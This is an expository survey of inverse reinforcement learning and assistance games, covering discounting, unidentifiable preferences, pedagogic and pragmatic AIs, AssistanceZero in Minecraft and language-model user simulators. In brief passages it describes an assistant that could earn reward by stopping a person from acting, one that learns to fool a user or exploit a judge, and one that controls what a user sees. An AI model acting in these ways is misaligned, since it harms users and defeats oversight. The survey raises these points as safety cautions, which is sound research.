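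Most models give a reward t steps away a weight of γᵗ, but behavioural studies suggest that people are closer to hyperbolic discounting, with a weight of 1/(1 + kt). A hyperbolic discounter can change her mind merely because time has passed. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of buying a gym membership, with a reward of −1, then exercising, with a reward of −16, and then enjoying the benefits, with a reward of 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so she buys the membership. Once she has it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she doesn't exercise. An AI that assumes exponential discounting can explain this only by supposing that she likes owning a membership.

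Even with the right model of how people discount, their choices may not reveal their preferences. For example, two people can each buy a gym membership, exercise one period later and get the benefits one period after that. The first person's rewards for these steps are −1, −16 and 30. The second person likes owning a membership and has rewards of 1, −2 and 2. Both discount hyperbolically with k = 1 and don't foresee their change of mind. Buying is worth 1 to the first and about 0.67 to the second, compared with 0 for going home, so both buy. When the time comes to exercise, it's worth −1 to each of them, so both go home. But with a steady discount factor of 0.9, exercising is worth −16 + 27 = 11 to the first and −2 + 1.8 = −0.2 to the second, so an assistant should encourage the first to exercise and leave the second alone.

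Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly every environment where episodes must end, any reward function has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour but has a different best policy under exponential discounting. The only exception is when the two kinds of discounting agree over the first step.

### Preferences and irrationality

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an AI can infer about a person if it knows neither what she wants nor how she plans. They describe her by a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is her planner, which maps any reward function to a policy and contains all her biases. Even if the AI knows her entire policy π, every pair with p(R) = π explains it.

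Every possible reward function belongs to such a pair, because there is always a planner that produces π regardless of the reward. Her behaviour therefore rules out no preferences at all. If a traveller always buys the cheapest flight, for example, each of these explanations fits perfectly:

| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| To save money | Picks the best option |
| To waste money | Picks the worst option |
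| Nothing | Buys the cheapest flight whatever she wants |
| To do whatever she in fact does | Picks the option with the highest immediate reward |

Without further assumptions, the AI has no safe policy either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that for any policy the AI follows, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

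#### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists often choose the simplest of several rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair (p, R) by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Adding one step, which applies p to R, turns a program for (p, R) into a program for π, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than π itself. The empty explanations, that she wants nothing or that she wants to do whatever she does, need programs only slightly longer than the one for π, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be.

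A realistic explanation would have to include a lot more, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what she will pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. But turning that explanation into its opposite takes only two minus signs, one on the planner and one on the reward. Simplicity therefore can't determine whether she is good at pursuing her goals or bad at pursuing the opposite ones.

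The arguments about empty and opposite explanations are proofs, provided that the programming language can express operations such as changing a sign briefly. The claim that realistic explanations are much more complex is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence that judgements of rationality differ between cultures and even within one person, and with the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. The problem of opposite preferences doesn't depend on that conjecture, and it seems to me the more serious one for an assistant. *[removed]*

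## Assistance games, in which only the person knows the goal

So far, the AI has interpreted a person's choices as if she made them only for her own benefit. But a person who knows the AI is watching can do better by considering what it will infer from her choices. In an assistance game, she chooses with the AI's interpretation in mind, and the AI accounts for this when it interprets her choices.

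### A shared reward and one secret

An assistance game is the general model of human-AI interaction without the separate observations, so θ is the only hidden information. θ stays fixed, and both parties know the starting probabilities P₀(s, θ). They share one reward, so each pair of policies has a single score, the joint return J(πᴴ, πᴬ), which is the expected discounted sum of rewards.

The AI shares the person's reward, so if she wants coffee, its aim is for her to get coffee. It doesn't have to share her tastes or aim to get coffee for itself.

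An optimal pair of policies has the highest possible J. Two policies that are best responses to each other form an equilibrium. Every optimal pair is an equilibrium, but some equilibria are not optimal. In an example by Hadfield-Menell, a person demonstrates a task that she can do equally well by two routes, and the AI must later decide whether to enter an area with lava, which some people like and others dislike. If she picks a route at random, the AI learns nothing about lava from her choice and ignores it, so she has no reason to stop picking at random. Both would do better if one route meant "avoid lava" and the other meant "lava is fine", but neither can establish that code without the other.

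### When the best action is one that informs

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a game about office supplies to illustrate the value of informing the AI. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She first makes either two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The AI, which starts out treating every θ as equally likely, then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips.

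If she ignored the AI, she would make two of whichever item she preferred, and one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. An AI that expects this responds to two staples with 90 staples, to one of each with 50 of each, and to two paperclips with 90 paperclips. Suppose that θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples:

| Her action | Value of her items | The AI's response | Value of its items | Total |
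|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

She gives up 0.02 herself and gains 4.10 from the AI. Her best response is to make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55). The AI's responses are still optimal against this new policy, so the two policies form an equilibrium. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is the AI's best response to a person who acts as if the AI weren't there, but acting that way isn't always the person's best response.

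In simulations described by Hadfield-Menell, a person steered a robot around a grid, and the robot then had to act alone from a random position. A person who only maximised her reward went to the best spot and stayed there, while one who was teaching the robot visited every good area. Teaching reduced the robot's average loss, relative to a robot that knew her reward function, from 11.3 to 0.2 when the function had three parameters and from 16.1 to 4.3 when it had ten. Teaching worked best when the robot assumed she was moderately consistent. If the robot assumes she acts randomly, it learns nothing from her route, and if it assumes she acts perfectly, many reward functions fit the same route.

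### Reducing the game to a POMDP

Planning for several decision makers with private observations takes an extreme amount of computation. Because θ is the only private information here, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could replace the two parties with one imaginary coordinator whose planning problem is a POMDP.

1. The state of the POMDP is the pair (s, θ). The coordinator sees s and holds a belief b about θ.
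2. The coordinator chooses an action aᴬ for the AI and a rule δ for the person, which assigns an action to each possible θ. In a cooking task, δ might be "prepare bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup".
3. The person applies the rule to her own θ and takes the action aᴴ = δ(θ).
4. The coordinator sees aᴴ, rules out every θ to which δ assigns a different action, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. This gives the new belief b′.
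5. The transition function yields the next state s′, and the next round starts from s′ and b′.

The coordinator knows only what the AI knows, so the person and the AI can carry out any plan the coordinator makes. The coordinator can also imitate any pair of policies by choosing, after each history, the rule δ that the person's policy would follow. The coordinator's best plan is therefore an optimal pair of policies for the game. Since a POMDP has an optimal policy that depends only on the current belief, some optimal pair depends only on s, b and, for the person, θ.

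The value of a state and belief shows why she may choose to inform:

V(s, b) = max [ Σ b(θ) R(s, δ(θ), aᴬ; θ) + γ E V(s′, b′) ]

The maximum is over δ and aᴬ. The first term is the immediate reward, and the second depends on b′, which is more precise if δ assigns different actions to different values of θ. A rule that gives up some immediate reward can still be the best one if the AI learns enough about θ from the person's action.

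The coordinator's problem is hard because there can be so many rules. The coordinator chooses among |Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴬ| joint actions. With two recipes and four actions for each party (three ingredients or waiting), there are 4² × 4 = 64 joint actions. With three flights and 624 possible travellers, there are 3⁶²⁵, a number with 299 digits.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid listing the rules. The person knows both s and θ, so once the planner has fixed how the AI will respond to each of her actions, it can calculate her best action directly and search only over the AI's actions. On a cooking task with two ingredients and three recipes, this reduced the time to find an exact solution from 395 seconds to 0.1 seconds. With four recipes, the older method ran out of memory. The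 method doesn't require a perfectly rational person, because the planner can use the Boltzmann rule in place of her best action. Much larger games still need approximate methods.

### Pedagogic people and pragmatic AIs

A pedagogic person chooses her actions partly for what they will teach the AI. A pragmatic AI interprets her actions assuming that she does this.

In one of Malik and colleagues' examples, a sandwich needs one portion of meat and two of bread, and soup needs one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. The AI prepares meat first. If the person ignored the AI, she would choose at random from the ingredients in her dish. She would prepare bread with probability 1/2 if she wanted a sandwich, which has two ingredients, and 1/3 if she wanted soup, which has three. Seeing bread would therefore raise the AI's belief that she wants a sandwich only from 0.5 to 0.6.

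In the optimal pair, she starts with tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing would waste a turn if she were cooking alone, but here the AI can infer from it that she doesn't want soup. In simulations, optimal pairs made the right dish every time, while an AI that assumed she was ignoring it failed up to half the time.

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, extended this to Boltzmann-rational people. Her choice probabilities depend on how the AI will update its belief, and the AI's update depends on her choice probabilities. Fisac and colleagues look for a pair that satisfies both conditions at once, working backwards from the last turn. They compared the two approaches in a simulated kitchen with four recipes:

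| The person's rationality | Right dish, AI assumes she ignores it | Right dish, pedagogic person and pragmatic AI |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

These figures assume that the person and the AI are using the same code, but there may be several to choose from. If a person can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object, matching the colours is the obvious code, but swapping them works just as well if both parties expect it. Fisac and colleagues suggest that people settle on whichever code stands out, and that AIs will need to take this into account.

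### A chain of four models

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* provides a method for reaching a code in a few steps, starting from how a person would act alone. It builds four models, each a response to the one before:

1. The *solo person* ignores the AI. She chooses by the Boltzmann rule, valuing each action by what she can achieve if she finishes the task by herself.
2. The *literal AI* assumes that she is the solo person and updates its belief by Bayes' rule. It then picks its response by a Boltzmann rule with its own parameter, βᴬ.
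3. The *teaching person* anticipates the literal AI. For her, the value of a is the average of Q(s, a, aᴬ; θ) over the literal AI's likely responses aᴬ, where Q assumes that both parties know θ from then on. She chooses by the Boltzmann rule with these values.
4. The *pragmatic AI* assumes that she is the teaching person, updates its belief accordingly, and takes the action with the highest expected value.

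Only the pragmatic AI is meant for use. The other three are models that it uses to interpret what the real person does.

### The inference ceiling

In the paper's example, a person and an AI take turns placing blocks. Two blocks already form a small tower, and each player has one block to place, either at the side or on top. The person goes first and wants one of two shapes. The low shape needs both blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns 1 point, and each wrong block loses 1.

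Suppose she wants the low shape and the AI's initial belief in it is b. She places her block at the side. A perfectly rational solo person would do this with probability 1 if she wanted the low shape. If she wanted the tall shape, both placements would be equally good, so she would do it with probability 1/2. For the literal AI, Bayes' rule gives

new belief in the low shape = (b × 1) / (b × 1 + (1 − b) × 1/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

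This is the inference ceiling, which is below 1 whenever b is below 1. The calculation already assumes that the person is perfectly rational, so assuming more rationality can't raise the ceiling.

| Initial belief in the low shape | Highest belief she can produce |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 |

At b = 0.25, she can raise the literal AI's belief to at most 0.40. Placing its block at the side is then worth 2 × 0.40 = 0.8 to the AI, and placing it on top 2 × 0.60 = 1.2, so it builds the tall shape. If she places her own block on top instead, the AI becomes certain that she wants the tall shape and completes it with a block at the side. They therefore build the tall shape whatever she does, and the same is true for any b below 1/3.

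More generally, if k actions are optimal under her true goal and all of them are among the m optimal actions under the rival goal, the ceiling is

mb / (mb + k(1 − b))

In the cooking example, k is 2 for the sandwich and m is 3 for the soup, which gives the 0.6 above.

### How the pragmatic AI removes the ceiling

The teaching person breaks the tie between the two ways of starting the tall shape. Take b = 0.25 and βᴬ = 1. If she places her block at the side, the literal AI's two options differ in value by 0.4, so it places its own block on top with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.4)) = 0.60. If she places hers on top, they differ by 2, and it places its block at the side with probability 0.88. Both responses complete the tall shape, but the second is more reliable. Her expected scores are as follows:

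| What she wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Low shape | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.20 | 1.76 |

A perfectly rational teaching person therefore places her block at the side only if she wants the low shape. The pragmatic AI sees a block at the side, concludes with certainty that she wants the low shape, and completes it. The same reasoning works for any b between 0 and 1.

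*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* proves that, under two conditions, the teaching person and the pragmatic AI form an optimal pair for the whole game in the limit of perfect rationality, so the chain needs no further levels. First, the teaching person's best actions for one goal must not be among her best actions for any other. Second, the two parties must score as much with signalling as they would if the AI had known her goal from the start. The block game meets both conditions. The office supplies game meets neither, because there are far more values of θ than actions, and the person with θ = 0.49 gave up 0.02 to send her signal.

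The method also needs the literal AI in the chain to make occasional mistakes. A perfectly rational one would always complete the tall shape when b is below 1/3, so the teaching person would have no reason to prefer either placement. If the literal AI makes very few mistakes, her reason is very weak. Raising βᴬ from 1 to 10 lowers the advantage of the right first move for the low shape from 1.04 points to 0.04, so she has to choose far more consistently for the signal to be clear.

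The block-building experiment calculated both AIs' beliefs for a range of initial beliefs and values of β, with no human participants. As β grew, the literal AI's belief levelled off at the ceiling, while the pragmatic AI's belief approached 1, even when it started at 0.01. At b = 0.25 and βᴬ = 1, the formulas give the pragmatic AI a belief of 0.86 if the person has β = 5 and 0.55 if β = 2, but only 0.40 if β = 1, so a person with β = 1 would still end up with the wrong shape.

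### When people aren't teaching

A pragmatic AI reads meaning into choices that may have none. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, argue that a literal AI is the safer choice when it's unclear whether people are teaching. They prove that in any game with a shared reward,

J(teaching, pragmatic) ≥ J(teaching, literal) ≥ J(solo, literal) ≥ J(solo, pragmatic)

where each pair lists the person first. The first inequality holds because the pragmatic AI is the best response to the teaching person. The second holds because the teaching person does at least as well with the literal AI as the solo person does. The third holds because the literal AI is the best response to the solo person. Interpreting a teacher literally is therefore never worse than looking for lessons in the behaviour of someone who isn't teaching.

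The block game shows the size of the difference. Suppose that b = 0.25, that a quarter of people do want the low shape, and that both parties are perfectly rational when they act:

| Person | AI | Success if she wants the low shape | Success if she wants the tall shape | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Pragmatic | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Teaching | Literal | 0% | 100% | 75% |
| Solo | Literal | 0% | 100% | 75% |
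| Solo | Pragmatic | 100% | 50% | 62.5% |

The pragmatic AI fails half of the solo people who want the tall shape, because they happen to start at the side.

Milli and Dragan also tested the two AIs on routes that 60 people had taken through a grid with coloured tiles, some of which cost points. Each AI had to work out which colours were safe. In the teaching conditions, which made up half of the experiment's conditions, participants knew that a learner would see their route and that the learner's points would add to their bonus. The literal AI did slightly better than the pragmatic one even with people who were trying to teach, although that difference wasn't statistically significant.

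Part of the reason is that only 70% of the people in the teaching condition fitted the teaching model better than the solo model. In simulations with that mixture, the pragmatic AI's accuracy fell to 90%. That would still have put it ahead of the literal AI, so real people must have differed from the model in other ways too. Giving the pragmatic AI a model that predicted people's routes better didn't help.

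Malik and colleagues found a similar weakness in simulations with four recipes. AIs that expected the person to teach them made the right dish more than 90% of the time when she did, about 70% when she was rational but ignored the AI, and about 40% when she ignored it and also made mistakes.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* responds that a pragmatic AI gives people more control, whether or not its model of them is accurate. The table supports this, because a person can get either shape from the pragmatic AI by placing the right block first but can never get the low shape from the literal AI. This doesn't refute Milli and Dragan's ranking, which is about average results. Control also does little for a person who doesn't know that a block at the side means "low".

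This ranking, however, assumes that the literal AI is the best response to the solo person, which requires the AI's initial belief to be accurate. If the AI initially assigns a probability of 0.25 to the low shape but half of people want it, the literal AI succeeds 50% of the time and the pragmatic AI 75%, even if nobody teaches. In this game, the pragmatic AI does better with solo people when more than a third of them want the low shape. A designer therefore has a reason to prefer the pragmatic AI if they doubt the AI's initial belief, and the literal AI if they doubt that users will teach.

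#### Learning to teach

Milli and Dragan suggest making AIs easier to teach instead of making them more pragmatic. Another option is to train the people who teach them. *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2026) studies robots that learn to handle objects by imitating demonstrations. In simulation, varying the path, grip or timing between demonstrations lowered the robots' success rate by an average of 70 percentage points, even though every demonstration completed the task.

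Twenty novices then practised giving demonstrations. Half of them saw visual cues for the path, grip and speed that the robot learned from best, and the other half practised the same amount without cues. When both groups then taught without cues, robots taught by the first group had a success rate 63 percentage points higher with blocks. Two months later, that group was still ahead by 24 points on a task with an obstacle and 39 points on picking up fruit. The robots only imitated the demonstrations and didn't infer why people acted as they did, so all of the improvement came from better teaching. That improvement took deliberate training, which suggests that people don't automatically teach in the way a robot needs.

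A person and an AI can also develop a code together over many rounds. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a game in which the person's preference may change from round to round. The AI sees the person's action, responds, and then sees the reward. They give learning algorithms for both parties. Over enough rounds, these earn on average at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which complexity theorists consider very unlikely.

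In this method, the person rarely changes her policy and the AI adapts quickly when she does, so the AI has time to learn each code before it changes. The guarantee holds only if she follows the prescribed algorithm, which ordinary users wouldn't do, and if her preferences don't depend on what happened in earlier rounds.

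## Computing an assistant's policy and testing it with people

The cooking and block-building games had a few possible goals and lasted a few turns. Once a designer fixes a model of how the person acts, an assistance game becomes a POMDP for the AI alone, and solving it gives the AI's best response to that model. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* calls exact solutions intractable in general. An exact belief needs a probability for every possible goal, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the exchange. Even an exact solution could fail with real people if the model of how they act were wrong.

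### A building game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, studied a much larger game, set in Minecraft. A person builds a house from a plan that only she can see, and an assistant helps her. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each containing one of ten block types, including air. At each step, both players can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. There are more than 20,000 possible actions, although most are invalid at any given moment. An episode can last 1,500 steps. The hidden preference θ is the plan, one of about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier studies had used fewer than 20 goals.

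Let d(s, θ) be the smallest number of place and break actions that would turn the current state into the planned house. The reward is the progress made in one step:

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ)

A correct action earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 1, whoever takes it. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would reward mistakes.) Some kinds of help, such as digging out a foundation that the person has outlined, require little knowledge of the plan, while others, such as adding decorations, require a lot.

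### Why ordinary reinforcement learning did almost nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues first trained an assistant with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that makes actions more likely if they lead to more reward than expected. PPO could easily learn to build a house from a known plan, but when the plan was hidden, the assistant learned to build almost nothing.

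If a block is correct with probability p, placing it earns an average reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. An untrained assistant that is right one time in ten loses 0.8 per block, while doing nothing earns 0. Building is better than doing nothing only once the assistant can predict the plan well enough that p exceeds 1/2, and PPO has to learn both to predict and to act from the same reward. That reward is also noisy because it includes the results of the person's actions.

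The researchers tested each assistant on 1,000 houses that it had not seen in training, with a program that imitates human builders in the person's role:

| Assistant | House completed | Human model's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO with a changed reward and extra training signal | 74.1% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27% |

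The changed reward counted only blocks the assistant placed. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by preventing the person from acting so that it could place the blocks itself.

### How AssistanceZero works

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess by using tree search to simulate possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero can use the rules of the game to compute the position after each move and determine who won. In an assistance game, the next state depends on what the person does, and the reward depends on her hidden plan, so AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict her actions and the reward.

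Given the history, the network produces four outputs: probabilities for the assistant's own actions, an estimate of future reward, probabilities for the person's next action, and a probability for each block type at each location in the plan. The last output replaces the belief over θ and takes 1,100 × 10 = 11,000 numbers instead of 10⁴⁰⁰. It doesn't record how the blocks in different locations depend on each other, but the immediate reward for placing a block depends only on the plan at that location. If the network gives brick a probability of 0.7 at a location, the expected immediate reward for placing brick there is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

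One simulation runs as follows:

1. The search picks an action for the assistant, favouring actions with a high estimated value and promising ones that it has rarely tried.
2. It draws an action for the person from the network's predictions.
3. It works out the next state and averages the reward over the predicted plan.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a history that it has not yet explored, where the network estimates the remaining reward.
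5. It uses the total to update the estimated value of each action along the way.

During training, the assistant's search runs 100 simulations before each action. After a batch of games, the training procedure adjusts the network to bring its action probabilities closer to the search's choices and its value estimates closer to the rewards earned. It also compares the network's other predictions with the human model's actual actions and with the true plan, which the assistant never sees while playing. The assistant then uses the updated network in the next batch.

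Turning off the search after training did not change the results, so AssistanceZero's advantage over PPO came from better training rather than extra computation during play. A version of the network without memory, which saw only the current state, did no useful building.

### Choosing a model of the person

An assistant trained with a model of a human learns to help that model, which may not be the same as helping people. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models, using 18 recorded episodes from five people. In half of the episodes, an experienced player who couldn't see the plan helped them.

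| Human model, building alone | Error in predicting people's actions | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising, trained with PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward-maximising, trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation of people | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation plus tree search (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The PPO model approximates a Boltzmann-rational builder, the usual assumption in the theory, but it predicted people's actions worst and built much faster than they did. Pure imitation predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it built more slowly than people. piKL searches for rewarding actions while favouring those to which the imitation model assigns high probability. It was close to people in both its individual actions and its building speed, and assistants trained with piKL models generally worked best with the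 other human models too. Assistants trained with the two reward-maximising models did worst.

piKL plans as if the other player will do nothing, so it is more like the solo person of the previous section than like someone trying to teach. However, half of the episodes it learned from included a helper.

### The study with people

Sixteen participants each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it once alone, once with AssistanceZero, once with an assistant trained by imitation, and once with an experienced human player. The order varied between participants to balance out the effect of practice, and nobody told them what kind of assistant they had.

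Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 ± 0.4 out of 5, compared with 1.7 ± 0.3 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 ± 0.5 for the human assistant (90% confidence intervals). With AssistanceZero, participants also needed significantly fewer place and break actions than when building alone (p < 0.05, one-sided test). They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After a participant broke one or two incorrect blocks, it would break others like them.

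The study is small, but the ratings for the two AI assistants differ enough to be convincing. The cause of the difference is less clear. The imitation-trained assistant learned from 10,000 simulated episodes and then from only nine in which a human expert was assisting, so more expert data might have improved it. Laidlaw and colleagues intended its training to resemble the first stage of training a chatbot. They left out the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, partly because raters would struggle to judge single actions when more than half of them are just movement.

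### What learning algorithms can guarantee

AssistanceZero has no guarantee of coming close to the best possible policy. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' algorithms do have a guarantee, published in July 2026, but for a game in which nothing carries over from one round to the next except what the parties learn. It limits the assistance regret over T rounds:

regret = (1 − 1/e) × reward of the best fixed pair of policies − reward earned

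The difficulty is that the number of pairs grows exponentially. To get round it, they treat the AI's policy as a table with one response for each action the person can take. Given a table, she simply picks the entry that suits her current preference θ, so the value of a table S is

V(S) = max r(aᴴ, aᴬ; θ)

where the maximum is over the entries (aᴴ, aᴬ) in S. Choosing the policies then reduces to choosing a good table.

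Suppose a person has one of six equally likely lunch preferences and can press one of two buttons, and the AI can bring one of three trays. Tray A satisfies preferences 1 to 4, tray B satisfies 1, 2 and 5, and tray C satisfies 3, 4 and 6. B satisfies three preferences on its own but only one more when added to A. Functions with such diminishing returns are called submodular, and efficient methods exist for approximately maximising them. Choosing the most useful tray first gives A and then B or C, which satisfies five preferences, while B and C together satisfy all six. Finding the best set of trays is the maximum coverage problem, which is the source of the 1 − 1/e limit on efficient algorithms.

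The person's algorithm plans for both parties and carries out her half of the plan. The AI runs a separate learner for each of her actions. Their total regret is at most the planner's regret plus what the AI loses while adapting to each change of plan, so the planner rarely changes the plan. Over T rounds, the regret grows roughly as T^(3/4), or as T^(1/2) if the parties agree in advance on a code for announcing new AI policies. In both cases, the average regret per round approaches zero as T grows.

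It may do so very slowly. If each player has three actions, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the bounds' unspecified constants are taken to be 1, the first bound rules out total failure only after about 15 billion rounds and the second only after about 18 million. These are worst-case figures, and actual performance could be much better.

The AI also has to see the reward after every round, which an assistant often can't. The guarantee doesn't cover preferences that respond to earlier rounds. With three preferences and two signals, an adversary who chooses each preference based on earlier rounds can limit the parties to a success rate of one half, when the best fixed code would have achieved at least two thirds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open the case of a long task with one fixed preference, as in Minecraft.

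### From Minecraft to language models

Laidlaw and colleagues outline how to apply their approach to chatbots. Messages would be the actions, and written task descriptions would serve as θ. One language model would play the user, and another would judge the result. Because the judge would be given the true task, the assistant would gain less by fooling the user, although it might still learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

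Goals expressed in ordinary language are the main obstacle, because a request for help with a cake doesn't divide into locations with ten options each, as a house plan does. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say that existing solvers, including AssistanceZero, can't handle such goals, which is why REVOIR considers only a few guesses and looks one step ahead. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) also lets the goals change, as when a user asks for cake ingredients and later adds "no dairy". Its system uses a language model to propose sets of goals, discard unlikely ones and rank the rest.

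Ma and colleagues tested the ranking step separately on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the candidates included the right answer, comparing them in pairs identified it every time, whereas asking the model directly identified it 56% to 63% of the time. When the model had to generate the candidates itself, every method was right only 27% to 37% of the time. Generating the right goal therefore seems harder than recognising it. Ma and colleagues do not claim that their method is optimal, and most of their other tests used simulated users and language models as judges.

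Training against a simulated user is the part of AssistanceZero that carries over best. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) removed up to 15 details from descriptions of photographs and trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to recover them by asking questions. The reward was the share of missing details in the model's final description. With one question allowed per missing detail, training raised that share from 27.7% to 78.2%. Without questions, the trained model recovered only 13.6%, slightly less than the untrained one, so the improvement came from asking better questions rather than guessing better.

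This method, like PPO, learns directly from rewards without planning ahead. It probably succeeded because the model could already hold a conversation, exchanges were short, and wrong guesses were not penalized. The method also compared 32 attempts at the same request, which reduces the noise from some requests being easier than others. But when the trained models could decide how many questions to ask, they stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less.

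The trained model's skill carried over to real users. In a preregistered study, 76 people described pictures in 456 sessions and could stop answering questions whenever they liked. With the trained model, the resulting images matched the originals significantly better, and people answered fewer questions and spent less time. This is stronger evidence than the Minecraft study provides, but the task was narrow, and each person's goal was fixed from the start because she had a picture to copy.

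For broader tasks, the simulated user may be the weak point, as the human model was in Minecraft. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites growing evidence that chatbots make poor stand-ins for people because they are too predictable, cooperative and well organised. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes an experiment in which simulators fine-tuned for the role produced better assistants than simulators that were only prompted. But adding one realistic trait isn't always enough. M R and colleagues also trained a model with simulated users who lost patience, and it did no better with impatient simulated users than the model trained with patient ones.

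Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, train a coding assistant without inferring the programmer's goal. The assistant learns to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. Each training example ends just before the probability of the whole suggestion, as estimated by a language model, would fall below a threshold. Suppose the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.4. The first three together have a probability of 0.92 and all four 0.37, so with a threshold of 0.5 the suggestion ends after the third.

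In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative (p = 0.015). This assistant made 38% fewer suggestions than the alternative, and the programmers accepted them 31% more often. In Minecraft, a similar assistant that acted only when it was confident of the person's next action built just 2% of the house. The approach may suit code better because so much code is routine.

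## What a person can learn when she sees only part of the situation

In the Minecraft game, the person could see the whole world, and only her plan was hidden. Real users often see much less. A programmer who asks an assistant to install software may see only a log, and a traveller sees only the flights that a website displays. These users have to judge how well things are going from what they can see, and the AI may control some of that.

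### Judging by appearances

People care about the actual state of the world, but they judge it by their own estimate. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* (2020) gives the example of an AI that shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks her to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is happening in a country that gets little news coverage. If the pictures don't show it, she ranks that world as high as a similar one without a genocide. She ranks worlds low if their pictures show news reports of mass graves, and the AI may conclude that she wants mass killings kept out of the news.

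In the notation of the earlier sections, her utility U(s, θ) depends on the state s, but her choices depend only on her average estimate of it:

Σ b(s) U(s, θ)

Her choices depend on b, her belief about the state s, so an AI that learns from her choices also learns from her mistakes about s. It learns nothing about how much she values things that her choices never affect, such as the happiness of people she will never meet.

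Asking her to rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures doesn't solve the problem, because she would have to predict what each action would do. Some actions may even involve concepts she doesn't have, as genetic engineering would have for a premodern person.

Wentworth's main concern is that people's values are about things they infer, such as trees and other people's feelings, and some of those things may not exist. If someone wants ghosts to be happy, an AI that adopts her view of the world will make bad predictions, but a more accurate view contains no ghosts for the AI to make happy. Trees are easier because any observer looking for patterns in the world would find the concept of a tree useful. The pointers problem is to work out which things in a person's view of the world correspond to something real, and what they correspond to.

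Most formal models avoid this problem by assuming that the person and the AI describe the world with the same set of states and differ only in how much of the state they see. One such model is the partially observable assistance game, the general model from the first section, in which the person and the AI share a reward, only the person knows the preference θ, and each receives separate observations. *The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability*, a Berkeley thesis, also uses this game to study when an AI lets people switch it off.

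Private observations make the game much harder to solve. The earlier reduction to a POMDP required θ to be the only private information. According to Emmons and colleagues, finding an optimal pair of policies is now NEXP-hard, so the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the game. If the two parties shared all their private information, the game would become a POMDP again, which is probably easier to solve.

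### When her beliefs can be trusted

A person's beliefs are calibrated if, for example, things she considers 20% likely turn out to be true 20% of the time. Emmons and colleagues prove that she can form calibrated beliefs about the state if she knows the game and the AI's policy, even if the AI withholds information. She treats the AI as part of her environment and applies Bayes' rule to what she sees, counting missing information as evidence too.

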